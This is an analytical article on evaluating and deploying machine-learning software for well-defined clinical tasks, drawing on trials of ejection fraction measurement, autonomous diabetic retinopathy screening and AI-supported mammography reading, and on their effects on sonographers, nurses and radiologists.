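# Automating well-defined clinical tasks with machine learning: evaluation, deployment and the effect on clinical staff

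## What a well-defined clinical task is and how its automation is tested

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. In medicine the examples are usually records that clinicians have labelled, such as eye photographs marked diseased or healthy, and a program trained on enough of them can label new photographs. Its use is called assistive if a clinician sees the label and makes the decision, and autonomous if the clinic acts on the label without a clinician reviewing the case.

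The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Implementation Challenge* makes nearly the same distinction, between "decision support" and "automation", and its example of automation is a dictation program that puts a finished note into the patient's record. But Heo, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, call a measurement "fully automated" if no person has to make it, even if a clinician must still check it. So a buyer cannot tell from the word "automated" on a product which kind of use it is for.

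### The case for starting with well-defined tasks

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) advises machine-learning researchers to look first at well-defined tasks, meaning those whose possible inputs and outputs are known in advance. Its main example is reading medical images, because clinicians train intensively to diagnose from one kind of image. By 2018, programs had matched physicians at tasks including detecting diabetic eye disease and hip fractures.

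The paper makes two practical claims about well-defined tasks. First, they need "the least amount of domain adaptation and investment", meaning that researchers can use methods from other fields with little reworking for medicine. Second, testing is straightforward because the software's performance can be compared with that of the people who already do the task. The paper also advises using algorithms to improve the clinical workflow, not to replace clinical staff, and predicts that clinical roles will evolve and leave staff more time with patients.

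Ghassemi and colleagues' advice against replacing staff does not follow from the rest of their argument. If a program does a task at least as well as the person who does it now, and everyone agrees on how to score the task, those premises support taking the person off the task as much as keeping them on it. The review even mentions "task replacement" one sentence before rejecting the replacement of staff. The argument needs a further premise, either that the clinician's check adds something to the software's answer or that the clinician's work includes much more than the task. The review later touches on both, noting that clinical staff are caregivers as well as experts and that physicians and software may have complementary strengths.

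The definition is also looser than it looks, because a task can have a known set of possible outputs without a clear right one. Ghassemi and colleagues include setting the order of patients in an emergency department and summarising a medical record among their routine processes to automate. A triage category comes from a short list, but two good nurses may choose different categories for the same patient, and a summary does not come from a list at all. The review also describes a related problem with labels. A billing code for pneumonia may only mean that somebody screened the patient for it. A program that predicts death from everything in the record up to the last hour may learn to detect that staff have just switched off a ventilator, in which case it would score very well but have no practical use. Sepsis alerts are harder still, because clinicians dispute the label itself.

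Task automation is the first of three categories in the review, and each calls for a different kind of test. The second, clinical support, helps with work that suffers when clinicians are short of time, such as choosing a safe default dose or piecing together a history from scattered visits. One earlier model identified domestic abuse up to 30 months before the health system did. For clinical support, the researcher has to define the input, the output and the measure of success with the staff, and the test is whether outcomes improve when clinicians use the tool, rather than whether the tool outperforms them. The third category, expanding clinical capacities, covers things that the health system hardly does at present, such as continuous monitoring through wearable devices. Because there is no current performance to beat, Ghassemi and colleagues ask for evidence of innovation and clinical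 value, and for clinicians to be more closely involved than in the other two categories.

### A task with a number for an answer

The heart's ejection fraction shows how this works in practice. It is the share of the blood in the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, that leaves with each beat:

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

End-diastolic volume (EDV) is the chamber's volume when it is fullest, and end-systolic volume (ESV) is its volume when it is emptiest. A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres at its fullest and 50 at its emptiest ejects 70, so its ejection fraction is 70/120, or about 58%.

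To get the two volumes, a sonographer, the specialist who performs heart ultrasound scans, traces the inner wall of the chamber in one frame where it is full and one where it is empty. A formula then divides each outlined chamber into a stack of thin discs and adds up their volumes. The task fits the definition well because its input is a set of ultrasound videos and its output is a percentage. A value of 40% or less marks one main type of heart failure, and at around 35% cardiologists consider implanting a defibrillator.

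Small differences in tracing can change the result, though. If a second reader traces the emptied chamber above at 56 millilitres instead of 50, the ejection fraction falls from 58% to 53%. Inter-reader agreement, meaning how often (or how closely) two clinicians give the same answer on the same case, is therefore limited even without software. This also affects the reference standard, the answer that a study treats as correct when it scores a test, because an ultrasound laboratory has no true value to compare against, only another human reading.

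### The 2023 trial

A sonographer usually scans the patient and makes the first reading of ejection fraction, which a cardiologist then reviews before issuing the final report (European Society of Cardiology, *Artificial intelligence assessment of heart function is superior to sonographer assessment*). In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) used software instead of the sonographer for the first reading only.

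The investigators used stored scans made at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles in the summer of 2019. They excluded 274 of the 3,769 scans because sonographers could not trace the ventricle. They randomly assigned 1,740 of the remaining 3,495 to a first reading by the software and 1,755 to a first reading by one of 25 sonographers. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the scans in their ordinary reporting program, each with one set of tracings on it. They adjusted the tracings if they wished and gave the final value, without knowing whether the software or a sonographer had made the tracings. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and could not tell for the rest.

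The software was trained on 144,184 videos recorded at Stanford and none from Cedars-Sinai. Testing it on another hospital's videos was better practice than is usual in the field. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* cites a systematic review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals on medical images, and only 20 of those studies tested the program on an outside group.

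The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the first reading by more than 5 percentage points. The trial by He and colleagues had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 5 points. Suppose cardiologists had revised the software's readings 1 point more often than the sonographers', with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences that fit the data) from −2 to +4. The software would have passed, although it might well be slightly worse. It would have failed if the interval had been −4 to +6, even though it might be no worse. The margin was also generous. The investigators had expected cardiologists to revise about 8% of the sonographers' readings, so software with a clearly higher rate could still have passed.

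Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the software's readings and 27.2% of the sonographers', a difference of −10.4 percentage points (confidence interval −13.2 to −7.7). Because the whole interval is below zero, the software was superior on this measure, not just non-inferior. Revisions that moved a patient across the 35% threshold for a defibrillator were also less common for the software, at 1.3% compared with 3.1% for the sonographers.

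The sonographer's median time on the measurement fell from 119 seconds to zero, and the cardiologist's fell from 64 seconds to 54. A cardiologist gave the final reading in every case.

A low revision rate is limited evidence of accuracy, because a cardiologist who starts from somebody else's tracing tends to stay near it. This was visible in the trial by He and colleagues, where each scan already had a clinical report from 2019. The final readings differed on average by 2.8 points from the software's first reading and 3.8 from the sonographer's, but by 6 to 7 points from the old report. The main outcome therefore partly measures cardiologists' willingness to leave a plausible tracing alone. The comparison with the old reports is better evidence, since the cardiologists did not start from those. The software still did better on that comparison, but by a smaller margin. The final value differed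 from the old one by more than 5 points in 50.1% of scans first read by the software, against 54.5% of those first read by sonographers.

There are other reasons to interpret the trial's result cautiously. He et al. describe the benefit as consistent across subgroups, but in the 648 scans with poor image quality, the AI's and sonographers' first readings were equally far from the final reading. The trial also excluded the hardest scans before randomisation. Finally, sonographers in the trial traced images that someone else had taken, which is not how most sonographers work.

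### What has followed

As far as its investigators knew, this was the first blinded randomised trial of such software in heart ultrasound. Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers*, later tested a commercial program on live patients at a Tokyo hospital. Each morning, a computer assigned the sonographer in one booth to work with or without the software that day. The study covered 585 screening examinations over 38 days. With the software, the time per patient fell from 14.3 to 13.0 minutes, examinations per day rose from 14.1 to 16.7, and measurements per patient rose from 25 to 85. Sonographers also reported less mental fatigue.

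Saving 1.3 minutes on each of 14 patients frees about 18 minutes, enough for one more examination and part of another, yet the sonographers did 2.6 more, so the saved time explains only part of the increase. The trial had only four sonographers, they knew which days they were using the software, and two of the study's authors came from the software's distributor. The trial also counts against the forecast that staff will have more time with patients. Sakamoto and colleagues state that the saved time went into further examinations, and only suggest that a laboratory could use it to explain results to patients.

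By November 2026 researchers had moved from automating a single number to drafting the whole echocardiogram report. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) covers the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, in which software-drafted reports were non-inferior to human drafts and cardiologists could not tell them apart. *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that cardiologists substantially revised 50.6% of the software's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones, and took 4.6 minutes to finalise a report instead of 8.5. This saving of 3.9 minutes is far larger than the ten seconds saved in 2023, and it is now the cardiologist's time that is saved. However, the software was judged non-inferior to human drafts that themselves needed substantial revision about half the time.

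A program can also be accurate on average and still make large errors in single patients. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a program that averaged 1.8 points below manual readings over more than 14,000 scans. Its limits of agreement, the band that holds about 95% of the differences, were 14.9 points either side of that average. For a heart that a person measured at 50%, the program might give anything from about 33% to 63%. Products also differ from one another. Heo and colleagues cite a comparison of commercial platforms on the same 116 people in which the programs disagreed significantly on six of ten measurements, although by no more than human readers do.

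*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review that includes the 2023 trial by He and colleagues, found that workflow software saved time but did not significantly change major cardiovascular events. The 2023 trial was not designed to detect such a change.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare disease

Often a clinic only needs to know whether the value is low enough to act on, not the exact percentage. Yes-or-no questions like this require different measures, including sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag.

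The probability that a patient with a positive result is ill depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. In a screening programme of 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the ill people and misses 1. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 108 people flagged, 9 are ill, or 1 in 12. This fraction is called the positive predictive value. In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same test produces 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, so nearly four in five alarms are correct. The same software therefore creates a different workload for staff in each setting.

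Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the least informative of these measures when disease is rare. In the screening example, the test is 90% accurate, but labelling everyone healthy would be 99% accurate.

*Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less in handheld scans of 867 people with suspected heart failure in Glasgow. The reference standard was a human reading of a full-size scan made at the same visit. Accuracy was 0.93, but only about 6% of the patients had an ejection fraction that low, so a program that classified every patient as negative would have scored about the same. Specificity was 0.95 and sensitivity was 0.61. The software missed roughly four in ten of the patients with the condition,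 and half of its positive results were false. It gave no ejection fraction for 39% of the handheld scans, while human readers could not give one for 24%.

The same study found the software interchangeable with human readers, as measured by the individual equivalence coefficient. This coefficient compares the average squared disagreement between software and humans with that between two humans, and it is negative when the software disagrees less with the humans than they do with each other. It was −0.40, which means that the average squared disagreement between software and humans was about four-fifths of that between two humans. Both findings can be true because most of the patients had normal hearts, and agreement on hundreds of normal hearts is little evidence of agreement on the few dozen weak ones.

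### The task and the job

A task is one piece of work with an input and an output, while a job is everything a person is there to do. Campbell and colleagues estimated that a full heart ultrasound, including its interpretation, takes an expert about 45 minutes. The measurement that He and colleagues automated took a sonographer about two minutes. Somebody still had to position the patient, find the heart between the ribs, get usable images and notice findings that nobody had asked about. Even in Tokyo, where the software took over most of the routine measurements, the examination got only 9% shorter.

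How much a hospital gains also depends on who did the task before. When the 2023 trial came out, the French cardiologist Florian Zores told AFP that the software would be less useful in France, where cardiologists make the first assessment themselves (Medical Xpress, 2023). The software would therefore not save two minutes of a sonographer's time there.

None of this protects the sonographer's job permanently, because tasks can be automated one after another. Automation went from producing a single percentage to drafting a whole report in three years. Heo and colleagues, who list a company, Ontact Health, among their affiliations, expect the sonographer to move from measuring to verifying, while the cardiologist supervises and remains responsible for the report. A laboratory may need fewer people for verifying. Whether it does depends on how many more scans doctors order once scanning gets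 cheaper, which can't be determined from a trial that times a measurement.

### Testing the software or testing the pair

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers can test an automated task directly against existing performance, and they reserved tests "in tandem with clinical input" for support tools. They also argued that automation should not replace staff. But if staff stay and look at the output, the automated task has become assistive, and the patient receives the joint work of the software and the clinician. Comparing the software alone with existing performance does not measure that joint work.

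The number of ill patients a clinician finds with the software can depend heavily on how they treat its flags, even when their separate scores stay the same. Suppose that, of 100 ill patients, the software alone would flag 90 and a clinician alone would find 85. At least 75 patients must be on both lists. A clinician who acts on a flag only when their own reading agrees with it may find as few as 75, fewer than either would alone. One who accepts every flag and adds their own finds will catch at least 90 and possibly all 100, but with more false alarms. Real clinicians fall somewhere in between, and some develop automation bias, the tendency to accept output that their own judgement should have overruled.

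*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* concludes that clinical evaluations should compare physicians with AI to physicians without it, because contests between physicians and AI give little insight into real use. That comparison suits an assistive tool, but a trial with no software-alone arm cannot show whether the task needs a clinician at all. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% unaided and 82% to 85% with AI. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, likewise found that teams of humans and AI outperformed both of their members less often than expected. The claim that keeping a clinician in the loop improves accuracy therefore needs evidence from the specific task.

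The ejection fraction trial holds up fairly well here because it tested two things. It tested the software as a replacement for the sonographer's step, with both producing the same output under the same conditions. It also tested the software and the cardiologist together, since the cardiologist saw the tracing and could change it. The trial had no arm in which the software's number went straight into the patient's record, so it does not show how safe that would be. A head-to-head comparison is the right test for autonomous use, provided that it counts every patient, including those whose scans the software cannot read.

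## Screening for diabetic eye disease: a result without a doctor's reading

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule, and that this share had not risen in 15 years.

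Screening must determine whether a person needs to see an eye specialist now or can wait a year. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that makes this assessment from photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

### From photograph to referral

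A nurse or medical assistant can run the examination, using a camera that usually works without eye drops. The operator takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A first algorithm checks that the four pictures cover the right area and that focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they fail, the operator tries again. In the pivotal trial, after three failed attempts, operators widened the patient's pupils with drops and had three more.

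A second algorithm uses separate detectors to search the accepted pictures for typical signs of the disease, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines their findings into one answer for the patient. Within a minute the operator sees "refer to a specialist", "test again in 12 months" or "insufficient image quality".

The cut-off for referral is "more than mild" retinopathy in either eye, or swelling of the macula (the central part of the retina). A patient with mild retinopathy therefore gets the same result as a patient with healthy eyes.

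### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training.

The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded eye images for drug trials. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients with a second camera, and added a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers graded each set of photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The readers had more information than the software, which made this a harder test than if both had used the same pictures. An almost identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study where the readers used the same images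 as the software.

The company had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA, and the software reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The formal statistical test was less strict, requiring only that the data rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the 85% target.

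The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 with mild disease or none. The published specificity is slightly higher than 556 out of 621 because the investigators corrected for having recruited extra high-risk patients partway through. Judged from the photographs, 38 people had disease that threatened their sight, and the software flagged 37 of them. Another test a year later may catch the milder cases it missed, provided the patient comes back.

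Those counts leave out people whose pictures the software could not use. Of the 852 participants with a reading-centre grade, 96.1% had usable images. The other 33 got no result, and ten of them had more than mild disease. A clinic would normally refer such patients, and counting all 33 as referrals leaves sensitivity at 88% and lowers specificity to 86%. The result therefore holds up when every graded patient is counted. However, keeping the share of unusable images this low required giving the drops to nearly a quarter of participants.

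The trial compared the software with a reference standard and had no arm in which doctors examined the same patients. Ghassemi and colleagues had in mind a comparison with the existing standard. Abràmoff and colleagues instead cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Comparisons across studies are weak evidence, but the gaps between the software's result and the two lowest figures are very wide.

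An ophthalmologist might also notice other diseases. The reading centre saw an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants, and the software flagged only five of them. The software also flagged 13 of the 26 participants with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. It is meant to detect only diabetic eye disease, so a patient told to "test again in 12 months" has not had a full eye examination.

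### Authorisation, liability and payment

Leaving the clinician out was reasonable for several reasons. The software's result leads to an appointment, not to treatment, so a false alarm means an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist, who corrects the error. Professional guidelines already specified an action for each grade of disease, which determined the cut-off. The authorisation also covers only adults aged 22 or older with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial had excluded people with symptoms such as lasting vision loss.

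The staff on site could not have done much to check the result. Abràmoff and colleagues note that primary care providers may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina. Requiring a competent reviewer would have meant sending the photographs to a specialist, and the patient would have gone home without a result. In the ejection fraction trial, by contrast, a cardiologist who could correct the tracing was already part of the process.

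If no clinician reads the image, somebody else has to answer for a wrong reading. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement the paper calls innovative but exceptional. This is sensible, since the manufacturer controls the program's accuracy and the primary care doctor has no way to judge it. But the contract settles only who pays between the manufacturer and the clinic, and does not by itself stop a patient from suing the clinic.

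The maker obtained authorisation through the ordinary federal route for medical devices, without a state waiver of licensing law like the one Utah later used for prescription renewals. A billing code for automated retinal analysis, 92229 in the standard American list, came after authorisation, in January 2021, according to Sylvia's *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (2024). Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) gives the 2023 national rate as $40.28, compared with $29.14 when a physician interprets the picture and $17.35 when other staff review it. A clinic therefore earned more from the software's reading than from a doctor's. Even so, a practice that screened 500 patients a year would bill only about $20,000, which would have to cover the camera, the software and staff time.

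### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google began testing its own program for reading retinal photographs there. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes but sent the images elsewhere to be read. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then usually waited another one to two weeks for an answer. One nurse told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Most nurses felt able to spot disease but not to grade its severity.

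The team observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the software could in principle return a result within ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%, but that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, while nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

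When the software rejected a picture, nurses tried to retake or edit it, sometimes without success. Patients who had no usable picture had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow connection delayed the whole queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients."

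Beede and colleagues report that some nurses hoped to learn from the software's results, and others wanted it to back up their own readings because doctors tended to dismiss those readings. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

In a larger study in the same national programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured the software's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the software had higher sensitivity than regional retina specialists (91.4% against 84.8%) and almost the same specificity (95.4% against 95.5%). The American trial had no such comparison with the existing standard. However, the specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test autonomous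 use.

The clinics referred 31.5% of these patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with disease. The software could match a specialist at reading photographs long before the clinics could reliably supply usable ones. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, puts the share of images rejected in the Thai study at 8% to 39%.

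American clinics also produce many ungradable photographs. MDedge covered a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. The pivotal trial achieved its 4% ungradable rate through repeated attempts, eye drops and staff who knew they were in a trial.

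Google has since continued its work in Thailand and announced a plan with the company Perceptra to screen one million underserved people there. It has also reported more than 600,000 screenings with the program worldwide.

### Uptake in the United States

American clinics have barely used the software. Glance cites claims data in which the billing code for automated screening accounts for 3,440 of 154,136 eye-imaging visits by people with diabetes from 2021 to 2023. That is 2.2% of the visits, and about 0.09% of adults with diabetes. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) counted 14,133 paid uses of AI software among 16 million privately insured adults between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 10,575 were for a single heart-scan analysis, and the remaining 3,558 were spread across retinal screening and about ten other services.

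The data in both publications stop in 2023, and use may have grown since. Claims data also miss any screening that a clinic does not bill for. The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but some of them may hardly use it.

The numbers are low partly because few patients with diabetes have their eyes photographed at all, which limits the effect of reading the images faster. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes in a large American cohort had any eye imaging. The researchers quoted by Glance blame the modest payment and the cost of buying cameras and connecting the software to clinic computer systems.

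Ghassemi and colleagues' claim about low investment is true of the research, where standard image-recognition methods worked, but not of clinical use. A clinic needs a camera, an operator, a network connection, a way to bill and a specialist with free appointments.

More patients get tested where a health system installs autonomous screening. At Johns Hopkins, annual eye testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at primary care sites that switched to the software than at sites that did not (Optometry Times, *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease*). *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults whom Johns Hopkins had referred to its eye institute, and linked referral by software to higher attendance among at-risk patients. Neither study assigned patients or sites at random, so other differences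 between the groups may explain part of the gain.

### Specialist productivity in Bangladesh

Two randomised trials have tested what autonomous screening does to a service. Both used IDx-DR, and both list its maker among their authors' affiliations.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at a walk-in eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where three retina specialists face far more patients than they can see. The investigators randomised 105 clinic days rather than individual patients. Every day, eligible patients with diabetes who agreed to take part had the software examination. On the 54 control days, they all then saw a specialist, whatever the result. On the 51 intervention days, those the software cleared went home and only the rest saw a specialist.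 The specialists did not know which kind of day it was.

The main outcome was productivity, measured as the number of patients with diabetes who completed a visit per hour the specialists worked. It averaged 1.14 on control days and 1.59 on intervention days, a 40% increase. For all the clinic's patients, the rate rose by about 20%, from 3.36 to 4.05.

The specialists saw patients with diabetes at the same rate, 1.12 an hour, on intervention days (858 in 763 hours) and control days (920 in 819 hours). The whole gain came from the 331 patients who finished with the software alone, two-thirds of those who took part on intervention days. Other patients with diabetes saw the specialists in their place.

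Participants who still needed a specialist had higher severity scores on intervention days, averaging 2.80 compared with 1.06 on control days. Abramoff and colleagues combine these scores with the visit rate to claim that productivity adjusted for complexity rose by a factor of 2.65. That overstates the change, because the calculation applies the 2.80 average to all 858 patients the specialists saw, although it comes from only the 163 participants whom the software passed on. The trial shows that more people got a result, but not that more people got treatment, since the number of treatments scheduled per day did not differ significantly (0.61 with the software and 0.70 without).

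Measured against a human grader, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9%, so it would miss about 6 in 100 people with referable disease. As a precaution, cleared patients in the trial were told to have a general eye examination after three months instead of the usual twelve. A clinic that kept this rule would lose some of the visits it had saved. The gain also depends on there always being more patients waiting. Where patients have appointments, a saved visit lets the clinic see someone else only if the slot is booked.

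### Completed examinations among young people

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues tested access to screening rather than throughput. They randomised 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a children's diabetes centre in Baltimore. One group had the software examination during their visit to the centre. The other got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to arrange it. Within six months, 18 of 82 patients in the referral group (22%) had been examined, compared with all 81 in the software group.

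The 100% was close to guaranteed, since the patients were examined while they were already in the building. The referral group's result was surprising because the investigators had expected about 60% to go, and only about a fifth did, even with the extra explanation.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the camera. A third group, with photographs taken at the visit and read later by a person, would also have had a photograph completion rate near 100%. Wolf and colleagues considered remote reading as the comparison but chose the specialist examination because it is the standard of care. The software's distinct contribution is the immediate result, and as evidence of its benefit they cite another randomised trial, in which follow-through was 30% higher when patients got results on the spot than when they waited three to five days.

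In Wolf and colleagues' own trial, the software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist. The researchers compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but the flagged patients had just heard that they had eye disease, whereas the referral group needed a routine check.

Many of those 25 patients received false positives. The FDA had not cleared the software for this age group, so a retina specialist also reviewed all the images. Judged against that review, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. With 25 of 81 patients flagged, those figures imply about 10 true cases and 15 false positives. In the pivotal trial, where the disease was more common and specificity was higher, only 65 of 238 positive results were false. A children's clinic that adopts the software should expect most of its referrals to be unnecessary.

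### What replacement means here

In most American primary care practices, the software doesn't replace anyone, because the patients it screens would otherwise have gone without a reading. It also sends some of them to ophthalmologists who would not have seen them that year. In Bangladesh, by contrast, 331 patients missed a specialist's examination that they would have had on a control day. The specialists there would have lost work if other patients had not been waiting.

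Software would replace staff most directly in England, where the National Health Service photographs the eyes of about 2.2 million people a year and up to three trained graders read each set of pictures. Using human graders, the programme helped ensure that by 2010 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults. The case for replacing the first grader with software is strong. Retinal Physician describes an independent test of eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. First-level human graders had caught 96.4% of cases of active proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and the eight systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5%. The best system would remove 77% of visits from the graders' queue.

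The worst would remove 26%. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease, so a health service buying retinal screening software cannot treat the products as interchangeable. In the screening model that the English studies evaluated, human graders still read every positive case and re-read a sample of the negatives. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, but other national programmes had not widely adopted such software by 2026.

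Automated screening adds new tasks for primary care staff. A nurse or medical assistant now takes the photographs, judges whether they are worth retaking and gives the patient a result that used to come from a specialist. According to AJMC (2026), one advantage is that staff can discuss the care plan while the patient is still in the room instead of calling them back. A smaller proportion of the patients referred to ophthalmologists have healthy eyes, but referrals still include false positives and everyone whose photographs failed. Ophthalmologists still examine, diagnose and treat all of these patients themselves.

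## Reading screening mammograms: one radiologist instead of two

Screening programmes offer mammograms (breast X-rays) to women without symptoms so that doctors can treat cancers while they are small. Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. As *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains, if both find something suspicious, or if they disagree, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall her for further tests.

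The second reading doubles the labour in a task where the vast majority of results are negative (Chae 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). About 2.1 million women attend screening in Britain each year, and fewer than 1% of examinations show signs of cancer (Zhang 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). Double reading is a harder standard to beat than the one in diabetic eye screening, where many patients would otherwise have had no reading.

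The reference standard is also firmer than in heart ultrasound, because a biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer. For women whom the radiologists clear, researchers have to wait to see whether a cancer is diagnosed before the next mammogram is due. Such a cancer is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers are new and fast-growing, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so their rate is a better test of a screening method than the number of cancers it finds.

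### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its protocol. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four screening sites in southwest Sweden enrolled almost every woman who attended; 172 of 106,106 declined. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer randomly assigned them to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

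In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations received each one. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all the others went to one. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images, but they could see the risk score from the start. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

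Most of the labour saving comes from this design. With double reading, 1,000 examinations need 2,000 readings. If 900 go to one radiologist and 100 go to two, the total is 1,100 readings, or 45% fewer. The trial had to establish whether radiologists would miss more cancers as a result.

### Fewer readings and more cancers

The first results, from a safety analysis of 80,033 women, came in 2023. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening is found to be safe*, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI-supported group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the double-reading group. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as not statistically significant (p=0.052). To meet the safety requirement, detection in the AI-supported group only had to stay above 3 per 1,000, according to The ASCO Post's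 *AI supported screen reading vs standard double reading in mammography screening*, so the software could have passed while finding far fewer cancers than double reading did.

By 2025 the investigators had detection results for all the women. Hernström and colleagues report 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women with the software and 1,027 without it. Of these recalls, 772 and 765 respectively were false alarms. The reduction in readings was still 44%, with 61,248 in the AI-supported group and 109,692 in the control group.

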